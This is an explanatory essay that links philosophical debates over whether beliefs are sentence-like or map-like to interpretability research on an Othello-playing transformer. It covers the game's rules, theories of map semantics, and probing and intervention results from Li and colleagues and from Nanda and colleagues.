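# Map-like representations in sequence models and the language of thought

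## Beliefs, representational formats and probes

Sequence models are neural networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one only on lists of moves from Othello, a two-player board game. The network never received the rules or a picture or description of the board. Yet the researchers could use the numbers inside the network to work out which squares were empty and which held a black or a white disc at a given point in a game.

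If a sequence model represents a game board, we can ask whether it has beliefs about the board and, if so, what form they take. It might have something like a sentence for each fact about each square, or something closer to a diagram of the whole position. Philosophers have debated these alternatives for human minds since the 1970s, with some holding that people think in an inner language and others that beliefs are more like maps. Sequence models are an unusual test case because researchers can read and alter every number inside them.

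### The rules of Othello

Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each square has a name made of its column letter and row number, such as c4. The game starts with four discs in the middle, white on d4 and e5 and black on e4 and d5, and Black moves first.

Every move in Othello must capture at least one enemy disc. The player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight row of enemy discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking. All the discs outflanked by the new disc turn over and take the player's colour. Discs that end up between two enemy discs only because others have turned over stay as they are. Discs never move to another square. A player forfeits the turn only when no capture is possible. When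 neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

Black's four possible first moves are c4, d3, e6 and f5. If Black plays c4, the white disc on d4 lies between the black discs on c4 and e4, so it turns black. White can then reply on c3, e3 or c5.

A list of moves thus records where players placed discs, but not what colour the discs are now. A disc may change colour many times after that, so one has to replay the game to know who holds a square. The lists that Li and colleagues used also did not record who made each move, which can be hard to guess if a player has forfeited a turn.

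### Propositions and the formats that carry them

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane and go unnoticed, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). People believe propositions, which are true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in two languages. Belief, desire, hope and fear are propositional attitudes, mental states that people report with a "that" clause. Two people can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when Black hopes that a corner is open and White fears that it is.

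There is less agreement about what propositions are. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a standard view on which they are structured objects composed of concepts. On a rival view, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. On the structured view, the proposition that d4 is black has one part for the square and another for the colour. On the set view, it is the set of all situations in which d4 is black, and nothing in it corresponds to the separate words. The proposition that d4 is neither empty nor white is true in exactly the same situations, at least within the game, so it is the same proposition on the set view but a different one on the structured view.

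Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from stored ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, stored attitudes would lie in the weights, the numbers set during training, and active ones in the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. A network's representation of the current position in a game would be active in this sense.

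A representation has a content, a vehicle and a format. Its content is how it represents things as being. Its vehicle is the physical state that carries the content. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) counts as part of the vehicle only the physical properties to which the system or reader is sensitive. On a paper map these are the printed shapes and colours, not the type of paper. In a brain they are probably something like the firing rates of neurons. The format is the way the parts of the vehicle combine to carry the content.

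The position after Black's move to c4 can serve as an example. In sentences: there is a black disc on c4, a black disc on d4, a black disc on e4, a black disc on d5 and a white disc on e5, and every other square is empty. As a diagram of the middle of the board, with everything outside it empty:

```
     c  d  e  f
3    .  .  .  .
4    B  B  B  .
5    .  B  W  .
6    .  .  .  .
```

Anyone who knows the conventions gets the same board position from the sentences and the diagram. In the sentences, grammar links the word "black" to the name "d4", while in the diagram, the letter's place on the page shows which square it describes.

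Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani doubt that a photograph of the politician Ursula von der Leyen has the same content as a verbal description of her face. They also warn against applying categories of public representation to inner ones. Whether something printed is a map depends on conventions and readers, and brains and networks contain no readers. They propose that the format of an inner representation depends on the constraints that govern which computations its vehicles can undergo, and that some inner formats may have no public counterpart. Calling an inner representation "sentence-like" or "map-like" is therefore a comparison, and the likeness has to be specified in each case.

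Reporting beliefs in sentences does not settle their format either. Camp (2007), in *Thinking with maps*, observes that people use maps, charts and diagrams all the time, while philosophers focus almost entirely on language and tend to distinguish mental states by the sentences we use to ascribe them. But in "she believes that the river is north of the mountain", the speaker supplies the sentence, and the mental state it describes could be nothing like a sentence.

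### Two accounts of belief

The language of thought hypothesis is the claim that thinking operates on inner representations with sentence-like constituent structure. The idea flourished in the Middle Ages and then faded, until Jerry Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the inner language, often called Mentalese, has words that combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on what its words mean and how they combine. To believe that whales are mammals is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning in a role that makes it available for inference and for deciding what to do. From that sentence and another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, the thinker can derive one meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal. The parts of a Mentalese sentence are literally parts of the mental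 state, so whoever has the whole sentence in mind also has its constituents in mind. Mentalese is not English, and introspection does not reveal it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, people can write sentences in ink, carve them in stone or encode them in the positions of electrical switches, and the claim is that the brain, described abstractly enough, encodes sentences too.

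The map account of belief draws on an image from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer" in his 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*. *The Next Swan* explains that Ramsey took beliefs to be instruments for guiding action, and that he was speaking of beliefs held consciously in words or images rather than habits such as an animal's avoidance of food that once harmed it. Later philosophers, among them David Armstrong, David Lewis, and David Braddon-Mitchell with Frank Jackson, turned the image into a theory. On that theory, a person holds beliefs through one or more map-like representations of how things are, and doesn't need a separate inner item for each thing believed. A walker who believes that the river is north of the mountain and that the oasis is east of it has one inner layout that represents both facts.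 The term "map-like" also applies beyond geography, though how far is disputed.

The choice matters because of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. For example, Mary walked to the refrigerator because she wanted orange juice and believed there was some inside. One might say in the same way that a network gave a high probability to c3 because it believed that d4 was black. If belief requires inner sentences and networks have none, this explanation is mistaken, however well it predicts the next move, because the state it cites does not exist. If a map-like state can be a belief, the explanation might be literally true. Chalmers traces the issue to a classic 1989 discussion by William Ramsey (not the Ramsey of the map), Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, and recalls Patricia and Paul Churchland's view that belief and desire are crude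 categories which science may have to refine.

Some philosophers would deny that the inner format matters so much. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react as though it were so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone has looked inside his head. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take a similar approach to language models and ask how well a belief inferred from a model's behaviour predicts its outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both inner representations and dispositions to act.

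Chalmers counts a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings as a "generalized propositional attitude", since it can be accurate or inaccurate even if nothing in it resembles a sentence. Its content could be a set of possible worlds or a spatial structure. This broader category lets researchers ask what a network represents without first deciding whether it has a mind, though it leaves open whether the network's state is a belief in the ordinary sense.

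### Inside a transformer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights example by example to reduce the network's error on some task. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a language model's task as assigning a probability to every item that could come next, given the items so far. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model should give "be" a high probability.

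The items are tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. The Othello network has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can put a disc (the four middle squares are full from the start). The tokens begin as arbitrary labels, and nothing in the input indicates that c4 and c5 are neighbouring squares.

Most current sequence models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the Othello network). Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and 512 numbers fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so researchers talk about distances and directions among activations. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, eight in the Othello network. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds a weighted mixture of information from the vectors for earlier moves to each move's vector. The network computes these weights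 afresh for each input according to what is relevant. Further calculations transform the result before the next layer. A game of 20 moves therefore produces a grid of 8 by 20 vectors. A last step uses the top vector for the latest move to compute a score for each of the 60 squares, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next move.

These vectors, the activations, are the obvious place to look for a representation of the board, but it is less clear how to divide them into representational vehicles. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, proposes that directions in activation space carry some contents and distances between activations carry others, and he expects several formats to coexist in one network. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that fixed features of the architecture limit transformers to simpler formats than those underlying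 human language.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression model trained to read a chosen fact off a network's activations. To make one for Othello, researchers run the network on many games and store its activation vectors. They label each vector with the true board state at that moment, which a short program can work out from the moves. The label records whether each square is empty or holds a black or white disc. They then train the probe to predict the label from the vector and measure its accuracy on vectors it wasn't trained on.

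A linear probe computes three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one for each answer, and the largest sum wins. In symbols,

p = softmax(Wx),

where x is the activation vector, W is a table of weights, and softmax turns the three sums into probabilities that add up to one. Geometrically, each answer has its own direction in the space, and the probe measures how far the vector extends along it.

A nonlinear probe puts another step in between:

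p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets the probe read facts that no linear probe can. Suppose the vector contains two numbers a and b, each 0 or 1, and that a disc is black when they differ and white when they are the same. No weighted sum can separate the two cases, because raising either number alone from 0 would have to move the sum towards black, and raising both would have to leave it at white. But ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) equals 1 when the disc is black and 0 when it is white. However, a more powerful probe may compute the fact itself from information that the network never combined. For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained probes on a network whose weights were still random.

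Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in a network's activations, and the network might make no use of it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

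An intervention tests for use. Researchers deliberately change the activations and see whether the output changes as the supposed content predicts. In the method of Li and colleagues, a probe first reads some board state B from the activations. The researchers choose a target B′ that differs from B on a single square, and nudge the activation vector x, step by step, in the direction that makes the probe report B′:

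x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x.

L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and B′, and α sets the step size. The probe's weights stay fixed. Later layers also use unaltered vectors, so the researchers repeat the change at each layer from a chosen starting layer upwards. They then let the network finish its calculation and compare its predictions with the legal moves on B′.

After Black opens a game of Othello with c4, White may play c3, e3 or c5. Suppose an intervention changes only d4 from black to white in the network's activations. On the altered board, c3 is no longer legal, because it depended on capturing the black disc on d4. The moves b4, f4 and d6 become legal, because each now traps a black disc between the new white disc and d4. If the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves, its predictions should shift from the old set of legal moves to the new one. No real game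 reaches the altered position after one move, because c4 always flips d4, but the rules still determine what White could play there.

Tests of this kind help to decide when an inner state is a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient: the state carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. His example is a street map of Toronto. Someone who uses it to find their way exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because the walker's behaviour does not depend on that information. Millière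 and Buckner also require that the system be able to misrepresent the feature, as the Othello network would if it treated d4 as white when the moves had made it black. Yetman leaves aside whether states that pass such tests are beliefs.

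## How a map differs from a sentence

If propositions are sets of possible situations, then a map expresses one, whether or not it is accurate. An Othello diagram, for instance, rules out every position except the one it shows. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, argues that maps are trivially propositional in this sense, because anything we can assess for truth counts. One could also divide a map into tiny cells, list the colour of each in a long sentence, and recover the map from that sentence. But people use maps and sentences very differently. Camp therefore asks whether maps have propositional structure, which a map can lack even if it expresses a proposition. This structure is a matter of format, and it shows in how changing a part affects the whole.

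### Four marks of propositional structure

Philosophers and linguists have proposed several operations that might bind the parts of a proposition together. Gottlob Frege thought of a predicate as "unsaturated", meaning that an object has to complete it. Others appeal to an object's having a property, or to predication. Camp borrows a definition of predication from the philosopher Michael Rescorla: terms fill the argument places of a predicate, which assigns a truth value to the things they denote. In "d4 is black", the predicate "is black" takes the square d4 and returns true or false. Other proposals are functional application, which generalizes predication, and Merge, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced and which forms a set from two items.

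Camp finds four features that all these operations share. They are digital, meaning they take a small number of separate items, usually one or two. They are universal, or nearly so, because they can combine a very wide range of things. We can say that a square is black, that it is overrated, or that it reminds Ann of her childhood. They are asymmetrical, because either the items play different roles or the order of combination matters. "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" contain the same words, but Merge builds {Bob {love, Mary}} for one and {Mary {love, Bob}} for the other. They are also recursive, so their output can serve as their input. From "d4 is black" we can build "Ann knows that d4 is black", and from that "Bob doubts that Ann knows that d4 is black". The result is a hierarchy of representations nested inside others of the same type.

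Other formats have some of these features. A family tree is digital, asymmetrical and recursive, but it isn't universal, because its branching points always represent common ancestry. Camp also expects some people to deny that language itself has all four features, so she treats them as a cluster.

*Thinking with maps* argues that a system of discrete parts with systematic rules of combination need not be a language. Maps have parts and rules, but according to the paper, these rules are spatial, symmetrical and holistic. They are spatial because the arrangement of markers on the sheet represents the arrangement of things in the world. They are symmetrical because neither of two markers is the subject or the predicate of the other. For example, putting the post office two centimetres to the left of the park is the same as putting the park two centimetres to the right of the post office. They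 are holistic because the position of each marker affects its relations to all the others.

Moving one marker on a map automatically updates its relations to all the other markers. Suppose a town map has markers for five buildings. The map represents a distance and a direction for each of the 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs of buildings. If the cartographer moves the marker for the post office, four of the ten relations change at once and nothing else needs correcting. With n buildings, one move changes n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 relations. Someone who had written the ten relations as sentences would have to find and rewrite the four that mention the post office, and could easily miss one. The sentences would then be grammatical but contradict each other, which can't happen within a single map.

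### Two theories that give maps predicates

Two formal theories treat maps as much more like sentences than this. Pratt published one of them in 1993. As Camp explains, its basic unit is a symbol X at coordinates (x, y). A function I assigns a thing to the symbol, and a function μ assigns a place to the coordinates. Then

⟨X, (x, y)⟩ is true if and only if I(X) is located at μ(x, y).

In the diagram of the Othello board after Black's opening move to c4, the letter B in column d and row 4 is true if and only if there is a black disc on d4. The whole map is true only if every symbol is true at its coordinates and nothing of a mapped kind is left unmarked in the mapped area. If there were also a black disc on f4, every B in the diagram would still be true, but the diagram as a whole would be false.

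Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi start from coloured regions instead, in *Parts and Places* (1999). In their theory a function f matches regions of the map with regions of the world. One region of the map is part of another, or touches it, exactly when the matching regions of the world do the same. Colours work as predicates. All the regions in one colour F together form an "atomic map stage", which is true if and only if

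(a) every region of the world that f matches with an F-coloured region has the property that F stands for, and

(b) the rest of the mapped world lacks that property.

A whole map is true if all its stages are true. The book chapter *Depiction and Composition* illustrates this with a world map in blue and green. The blue stage is true if and only if ocean covers all of the part of the world that matches the blue region and none of the rest. The chapter also notes that the theory is incomplete, because the conditions on f guarantee that the regions for Italy and France touch but do not settle which of the two is Italy.

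Chess diagrams are simpler because they have a fixed stock of parts. According to the chapter, one can work out what any chess diagram represents from what the two colours, six figurines and sixty-four squares stand for. An Othello diagram needs only two letters and sixty-four squares. Knowing what those 66 parts stand for, along with a rule for blank squares, is enough to interpret 3⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰.

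Camp accepts that both theories get the truth conditions of simple maps largely right. Blumson's *Mental Maps* takes this success as support for the view that maps and language share one kind of structure. Camp disagrees with the theories about how those truth conditions arise. A theory could correctly predict when a map is true and still be wrong that the map's parts combine as subject and predicate.

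### What it means to put a marker somewhere

Predication in a sentence does little more than apply a property to an object, which is why we can predicate so many things of so many others. Putting a marker on a map, by contrast, always means "X is here". The markers can be as arbitrary as words, and often are words, so they don't create this limit. Camp thinks it more likely follows from the spatial meaning of the operation itself. She finds it ad hoc to suppose instead that maps have predicates that their users only ever apply to locations.

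The argument is an inference to the best explanation, and it is weaker for some systems than for others. A code that weather stations use to send messages such as "rain, Leeds" and "snow, York" could have the grammar of a language but only ever describe the weather at places. Similarly, an Othello network has little need to represent anything except what is on each square. If its representations only ever mean "X is here", the reason could be the game rather than their format.

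Both formal theories also treat locations on the map as something like names for places. Camp doubts this because some maps are not about any particular place. In her example, the head of a drugstore chain draws one floor plan, with positions for toothbrushes, cosmetics and soda, and orders every branch to follow it. The plan doesn't refer to any particular place, yet a branch can match it or fail to match it. If locations were names, the plan would be a set of predicates with nothing to apply to. A defender of predication can reply that the locations work like quantifiers, so the plan means that there is some place with the toothbrushes, some place beside it with the cosmetics, and so on. Camp allows that this reply would save the claim that markers are predicates.

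Greenberg, in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, takes a position between the two sides. He distinguishes a marker's type from its location. Like a word, the type expresses a property by convention, as when green means forest. The marker's location relative to the rest of the map helps to pick out the thing that has the property. A single marker thus helps to pick out a thing and also expresses its property, while a simple sentence uses separate expressions for the two. Greenberg concludes that maps retain the deeper structure of subject and predicate but pick out the subject in a way unlike anything in language.

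### Blank spaces

If a map shows mountains in grey, we normally take a gap in the grey to mean a gap in the mountains. Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, calls this the Absence Intuition. If a map has a marker for some property, a location without the marker represents a place without the property. The sentence "d4 is black", by contrast, does not imply that d5 isn't. Casati and Varzi respect the intuition with clause (b), but Rescorla argues that this undermines their analogy with predicates, because whether a predicate is true of something depends on that thing and not on the things around it. He concludes that placing a marker on a map is a different way of combining parts from predication.

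As Camp observes, clause (b) also means that rubbing out a patch of grey replaces the claim that a place is mountainous with the claim that it is not, whereas deleting a sentence from a list only removes one claim.

Blumson would drop clause (b) and explain the intuition pragmatically, by what we expect of a cooperative mapmaker. If two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal for a journey and one says that Portugal is too mountainous, the other can infer that Spain is not, even though the sentence doesn't mean that. In the same way, a mapmaker who coloured the mountains grey would have coloured the gap grey too if it had mountains.

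Rescorla had considered this reply and offered a counterexample. Suppose someone cuts away every part of the map that isn't grey. Without clause (b), the cut map has the same truth conditions as the intact one, so Rescorla thinks it should invite the same inferences. But we can't infer anything from it about what lies in the gap. Blumson answers that two maps can have the same truth conditions and still invite different inferences. The intact map represents the land in the gap and leaves it uncoloured, while the cut map doesn't represent that land at all, so we can't ask why the mapmaker left it blank.

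Camp thinks the pragmatic explanation is right for at least many maps. If she draws a route to a party and marks a petrol station next to a McDonald's just before a crucial left turn, nobody will conclude there are no other petrol stations on the way. Pratt's rule against unmarked things is also pragmatic in spirit. He derives it from default reasoning, the habit of assuming that things are normal unless we hear otherwise, which people also apply to sentences.

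John Kulvicki (2015) tries to keep predication while treating the absence of a marker as part of what a map means. As Camp describes his view, a map's markers come in families whose members exclude each other. If blue stands for water, green for land and beige for beach, no spot can have two of these colours. Markers from different families can share a spot, so the same map could use texture to show how rugged the land is. A spot with no marker from a family has that family's "zero value", which means that the place has none of the features in question. Camp likes the idea of families but notes that Kulvicki does not explain why maps have them so much more regularly than languages do.

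Black, white and blank form a family of this kind in an Othello diagram. Blank is the zero value and means that the square is empty. When we described the position after c4 in sentences, we had to add "every other square is empty" because the list would otherwise have left 59 squares unspecified.

The pragmatic explanation is harder to apply to minds and networks, because they have no cooperative mapmaker who chose what to leave blank. In a network, how the other parts respond to a missing marker has to determine whether it means "empty" or only "no information".

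### Relations between things on a map

Camp's main argument concerns spatial relations. In Pratt's theory, a map amounts to a list of symbols with their coordinates. With such a list, one must use three items and some general facts about coordinates to infer whether the post office is closer to the park than to the grocery store. Conjunction does not supply the relation, because "and" only requires each statement it joins to be true. On the map, the distances between the markers already show the relation. Writers on diagrams call such information a "free ride".

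Casati and Varzi come closer, because their theory requires regions on the map to touch when the matching regions of the world do. But they also say that a map is a conjunction of its coloured stages. Camp argues that if conjunction were all that held the map together, one could print the blue and green stages on separate sheets, lay them side by side, and replace one without changing the other. Casati and Varzi could object that separate sheets break their rule about touching regions, since no green would touch any blue. Camp agrees, but replies that something stronger than conjunction is then combining the stages.

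Camp bases her case on updating because altering a marker changes the relations a map represents, regardless of what the reader finds easy. The difference between direct and inferred information is a weaker basis because it might be only psychological. As Camp admits, reading a map also takes mental work, most of it unconscious, and what is effortless for one person can be hard for another.

The updating argument works well against a list that spells out every relation, but less well against Pratt. Take the entries ⟨post office, (2, 3)⟩ and ⟨park, (5, 3)⟩, and suppose that neighbouring coordinates stand for neighbouring places. If we change the 2 to a 7, the post office moves from three units west of the park to two units east of it, and the entry for the park needs no change. The list would be out of date only if it also contained a sentence such as "the post office is west of the park".

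But this works only because the coordinates are numbers, whose order and distances can match those of the places. If the list used arbitrary names instead, it would also have to state which places are neighbours. Greenberg adds that Pratt stipulates which place each pair of coordinates stands for, so nothing in the theory makes nearby coordinates stand for nearby places. A list of coordinates is therefore already partly a map when nearby coordinates do stand for nearby places, and the clearest contrast with a map is a list of arbitrary labels.

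Camp suggests that a theory of maps should begin with the arrangement of the markers. A map would be true if, in some region of the world, the things its markers stand for have the same relevant spatial relations as the markers do. She leaves the details, including which relations have to match, for later work. Rescorla and others hold that a map replicates the geometry of the region it represents, and the obvious way to spell this out is that distances on the map are proportional to distances in the world.

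Greenberg points out that ordinary maps do not meet this condition. Suppose landmark A is nearer to landmark B on a map than landmark C is. If the ground is steep between A and B but level between B and C, the walk from B to A may be longer than the walk to C. The map is still accurate, because it represents only horizontal distances, as seen from directly above. Greenberg therefore replaces matching distances with geometrical projection from a viewpoint. A structural correspondence can thus be exact for some relations and absent for others, so anyone who claims to have found one should state which relations it covers.

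### Six properties of a language of thought

A different way to draw the contrast comes from psychology. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, defend the language of thought hypothesis with evidence from studies of perception, infants, animals and reasoning. They don't define a language of thought as any system of structured representations, because they accept that maps and images have structure too. They also agree with Camp that maps can be compositional, in the sense that the content of the whole depends on the parts and their combination. Instead, they list six properties that make a format more like a language:

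1. Discrete constituents. One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the other words as they were. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. Maps with separate markers do have discrete constituents, since one can rub out the post office and keep the park.

2. Role-filler independence. "John" is the same word in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of the one who loves is the same whoever fills it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that maps lack full independence of this kind. A tree marker in a new position also has new spatial relations to everything else on the map.

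3. Predicate-argument structure. A predicate applies to an argument to yield something true or false, and the vehicle itself has these parts. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite Rescorla and Camp, among others, for the view that maps often or always lack this structure.

4. Logical operators, such as "not", "and", "or" and "if". Ordinary maps do not contain them, but a system could attach them to whole maps. From "map A or map B" and "not map A", it could infer map B without examining the layout of either.

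5. Inferential promiscuity. The representations are available for inference automatically and without help from a natural language. Maps can also take part in computations. Rescorla's *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (2009) discusses models from robotics that navigate by computing over maps with geometric rather than logical structure. These computations are different from logical inferences, which depend on the form of a sentence.

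6. Abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general without representing any particular shape or colour. A marker on a map can be abstract in this way too, as when a cross stands for a church of any design, though the map still has to put the church somewhere.

So maps with separate markers share the first property and, to a degree, the last two. They have role-filler independence only in part, and Camp, Rescorla and Greenberg disagree about whether they have predicates. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not think that a language of thought must have all six properties, and they allow that a mind may use many formats. They claim that the properties tend to occur together, so evidence for some of them makes the others more likely.

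In one respect, an Othello diagram is closer to a language than a hiking map is. The letter B means a black disc wherever it occurs, and every square can have a B, a W or neither. The squares are like roles and the letters like fillers. So we could not tell from role-filler independence alone whether a network's board was more like a diagram or a list.

### Three squares in two formats

Suppose an Othello board had only three squares, a1, b1 and c1. The player to move has a disc on a1, the opponent has one on b1, and c1 is empty. The player to move would label the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty". The only legal move is c1, because a disc there would trap the disc on b1.

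One system encodes the strip in three sentences:

```
Mine(a1)     Yours(b1)     Empty(c1)
```

It also needs some rules:

- Every square is exactly one of mine, yours or empty.
- b1 lies between a1 and c1.
- A square is legal if and only if it is empty and a square of yours lies between it and a square of mine.

From these it derives and stores a new sentence, Legal(c1). Suppose a researcher then changes the first square to "yours". The system has to add Yours(a1) and use the first rule to remove Mine(a1). It must then find and remove the conclusions that depended on Mine(a1), in this case Legal(c1), and check whether any other move has become legal. None has, because no square on the strip is mine any longer. If the system stops too early, it will contain both Yours(a1) and Legal(c1). Each sentence is well formed, but together with the rest they are inconsistent.

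Another system encodes the strip as a row of cells:

```
before:   M  Y  .
after:    Y  Y  .
```

Here the change takes a single step. Each cell holds only one letter, so putting Y in the first cell removes the M. The order of the cells shows what lies between what, so the system doesn't need a sentence to state it. The empty cell used to have a Y next to it and an M beyond that, and now it has two Ys.

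But the row of letters does not include the legal moves, so the system needs a procedure to find them. The procedure starts at the empty cell and moves left across any Ys until it reaches an M or runs out of cells. Before the change, it reaches an M after one Y, so c1 is legal. Afterwards, it reaches the end of the strip without finding an M, so there is no legal move. The procedure has to run again after the change, just as the first system has to apply its rules again. Changing the map automatically updates the spatial arrangement, but not everything that follows from it under the rules of Othello.

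What each system stores also matters. Some game programs put a dot on every square where the player can move. If our map had such a dot on c1, the change would leave it outdated, just as it leaves Legal(c1) outdated. And if the first system stored only its three basic sentences and worked out the legal moves each time, it would never have an outdated Legal(c1). A successful intervention on a network's board state therefore does not show whether the information was in sentences or in a map.

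### Maps in computers and brains

A map inside a computer or a brain need not be laid out like a sheet of paper. Camp says in a footnote that it is still a map if it meets two conditions. It must have the function of representing a domain with a spatial structure, in a broad sense of "spatial". And its elements must really be related in such a way that changing those relations automatically has matching effects on what it represents.

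A program can store an Othello board as a list of 64 entries, numbered row by row from 0 for a1 to 63 for h8. Adding 1 to an entry's number gives the next square to the right, adding 8 gives the square below, and adding 9 gives the next square diagonally down and to the right. To look for captures in one direction, the program adds the same number repeatedly. The memory cells could be anywhere on the chip, because only the relations among the numbers matter. The numbering doesn't match the board perfectly, because h1 is 7 and a2 is 8. Adding 1 at the right-hand edge therefore leads to the left end of the next row, and the program needs a separate check to prevent this.

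For a network's activations to form a map in the same sense, directions and distances among them would have to correspond to relations among squares, and later layers would have to use that correspondence. The table below contrasts what researchers should expect from separate sentence-like items and from a map. An ordinary three-way probe alone cannot test for conflicting states, because its probabilities for mine, yours and empty always add up to one.

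| Test | Separate sentences | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Change one square, then check its relations to other squares | Relations stored as separate items stay the same until a further step corrects them | The relations change along with the square |
| Remove the information that a square is occupied | The state of the square is left open | The square counts as empty, if absence is part of the format |
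| Push one square towards "mine" and "yours" at once | Both can be present, as a contradiction | One replaces the other, or the result has no coherent reading |
| Compare the activations for near and distant squares | There need be no pattern | Relations among activations match relations among squares, and later layers use them |
| Look for one vehicle for "yours" across all squares | The same vehicle recurs | The same vehicle may recur, as in a diagram with letters |

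## Board states recovered from Othello and chess models

Li and colleagues' Othello experiment grew out of work on chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) trained transformers on written chess moves and used prompts to test whether the models kept track of the pieces. The models did well, but the tests covered only their outputs. Li and colleagues wanted to examine the activations too. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games for a network to memorize.

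### Learning legal moves

Li and colleagues trained two versions of their eight-layer network, which has about 25 million weights. They trained one on four fifths of the roughly 140,000 games between human players that they had collected, and the other on 20 million synthetic games in which a program picked legal moves at random. Random games contain no strategy, so a network can learn from them only which moves are legal.

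The researchers then tested both versions on new games and checked whether the move with the highest probability was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the one trained on human games, and 93.29% for a network with random weights.

Memorizing games could not explain this. Li and colleagues generated another 20 million games, leaving out every game that began with one chosen opening move out of the four possible, which excludes a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen. Some positions in the excluded games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, not positions.

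### Reading and changing the board

The linear probes of Li and colleagues performed poorly, though better than a probe that always answered "empty", which would be right slightly less than half the time. The best linear probe misclassified about 20.4% of squares on the network trained on synthetic games, compared with about 26.7% on a network with random weights, which still preserves some information about which moves have occurred. Training had made the board only slightly easier for a linear probe to read.

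Nonlinear probes, by contrast, had an error rate of only 1.7% in the seventh layer of the network trained on synthetic games. Their lowest error rate was 9.4% on the network trained on human games, and it was never below 25% on the untrained network. This difference is partial evidence against the worry that a powerful probe might work out the board by itself. If a probe could do so from any jumble of information about the moves, it should also have succeeded on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

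To test whether the network used it, they prepared 2,000 interventions of the kind described earlier, each changing one square. Half of the altered boards could occur in a real game, and the other half could not be reached by any sequence of legal moves. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the N moves the network rated most probable and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing, so each wrong choice counts as two errors.

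The intervention reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. The unreachable boards are the harder test because no game in the training data could have contained them, so a network that only matched the current game to similar games would have had nothing to match.

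A change to the network's board representation does not always last. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, and the probe for the next layer showed the original colour again. The network stopped reversing the change only when the researchers repeated it in the later layers. Unlike a printed map, which keeps an edit, the network recalculates its board from the moves as it goes.

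Li and colleagues also intervened on one square at a time to find out which squares a prediction depends on, recording how much the probability of the network's preferred move dropped. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

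### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Less than a year after the representation was reported to be nonlinear, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear one in the same network by changing only the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for the discs of the player whose turn it is and "yours" for the opponent's.

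Under these labels, each move switches the label of every disc already on the board except those it captures. After Black opens with c4, it is White's turn, so the black discs on c4, d4, e4 and d5 are "yours" and the white disc on e5 is "mine". Suppose White replies on c3 and captures d4. Now it is Black's turn, and the black disc on c4 has become "mine". The disc on d4 is still "yours" because it has changed colour.

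With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With black and white labels, linear probes never exceeded 75%, and nonlinear probes reached at most 98.7%.

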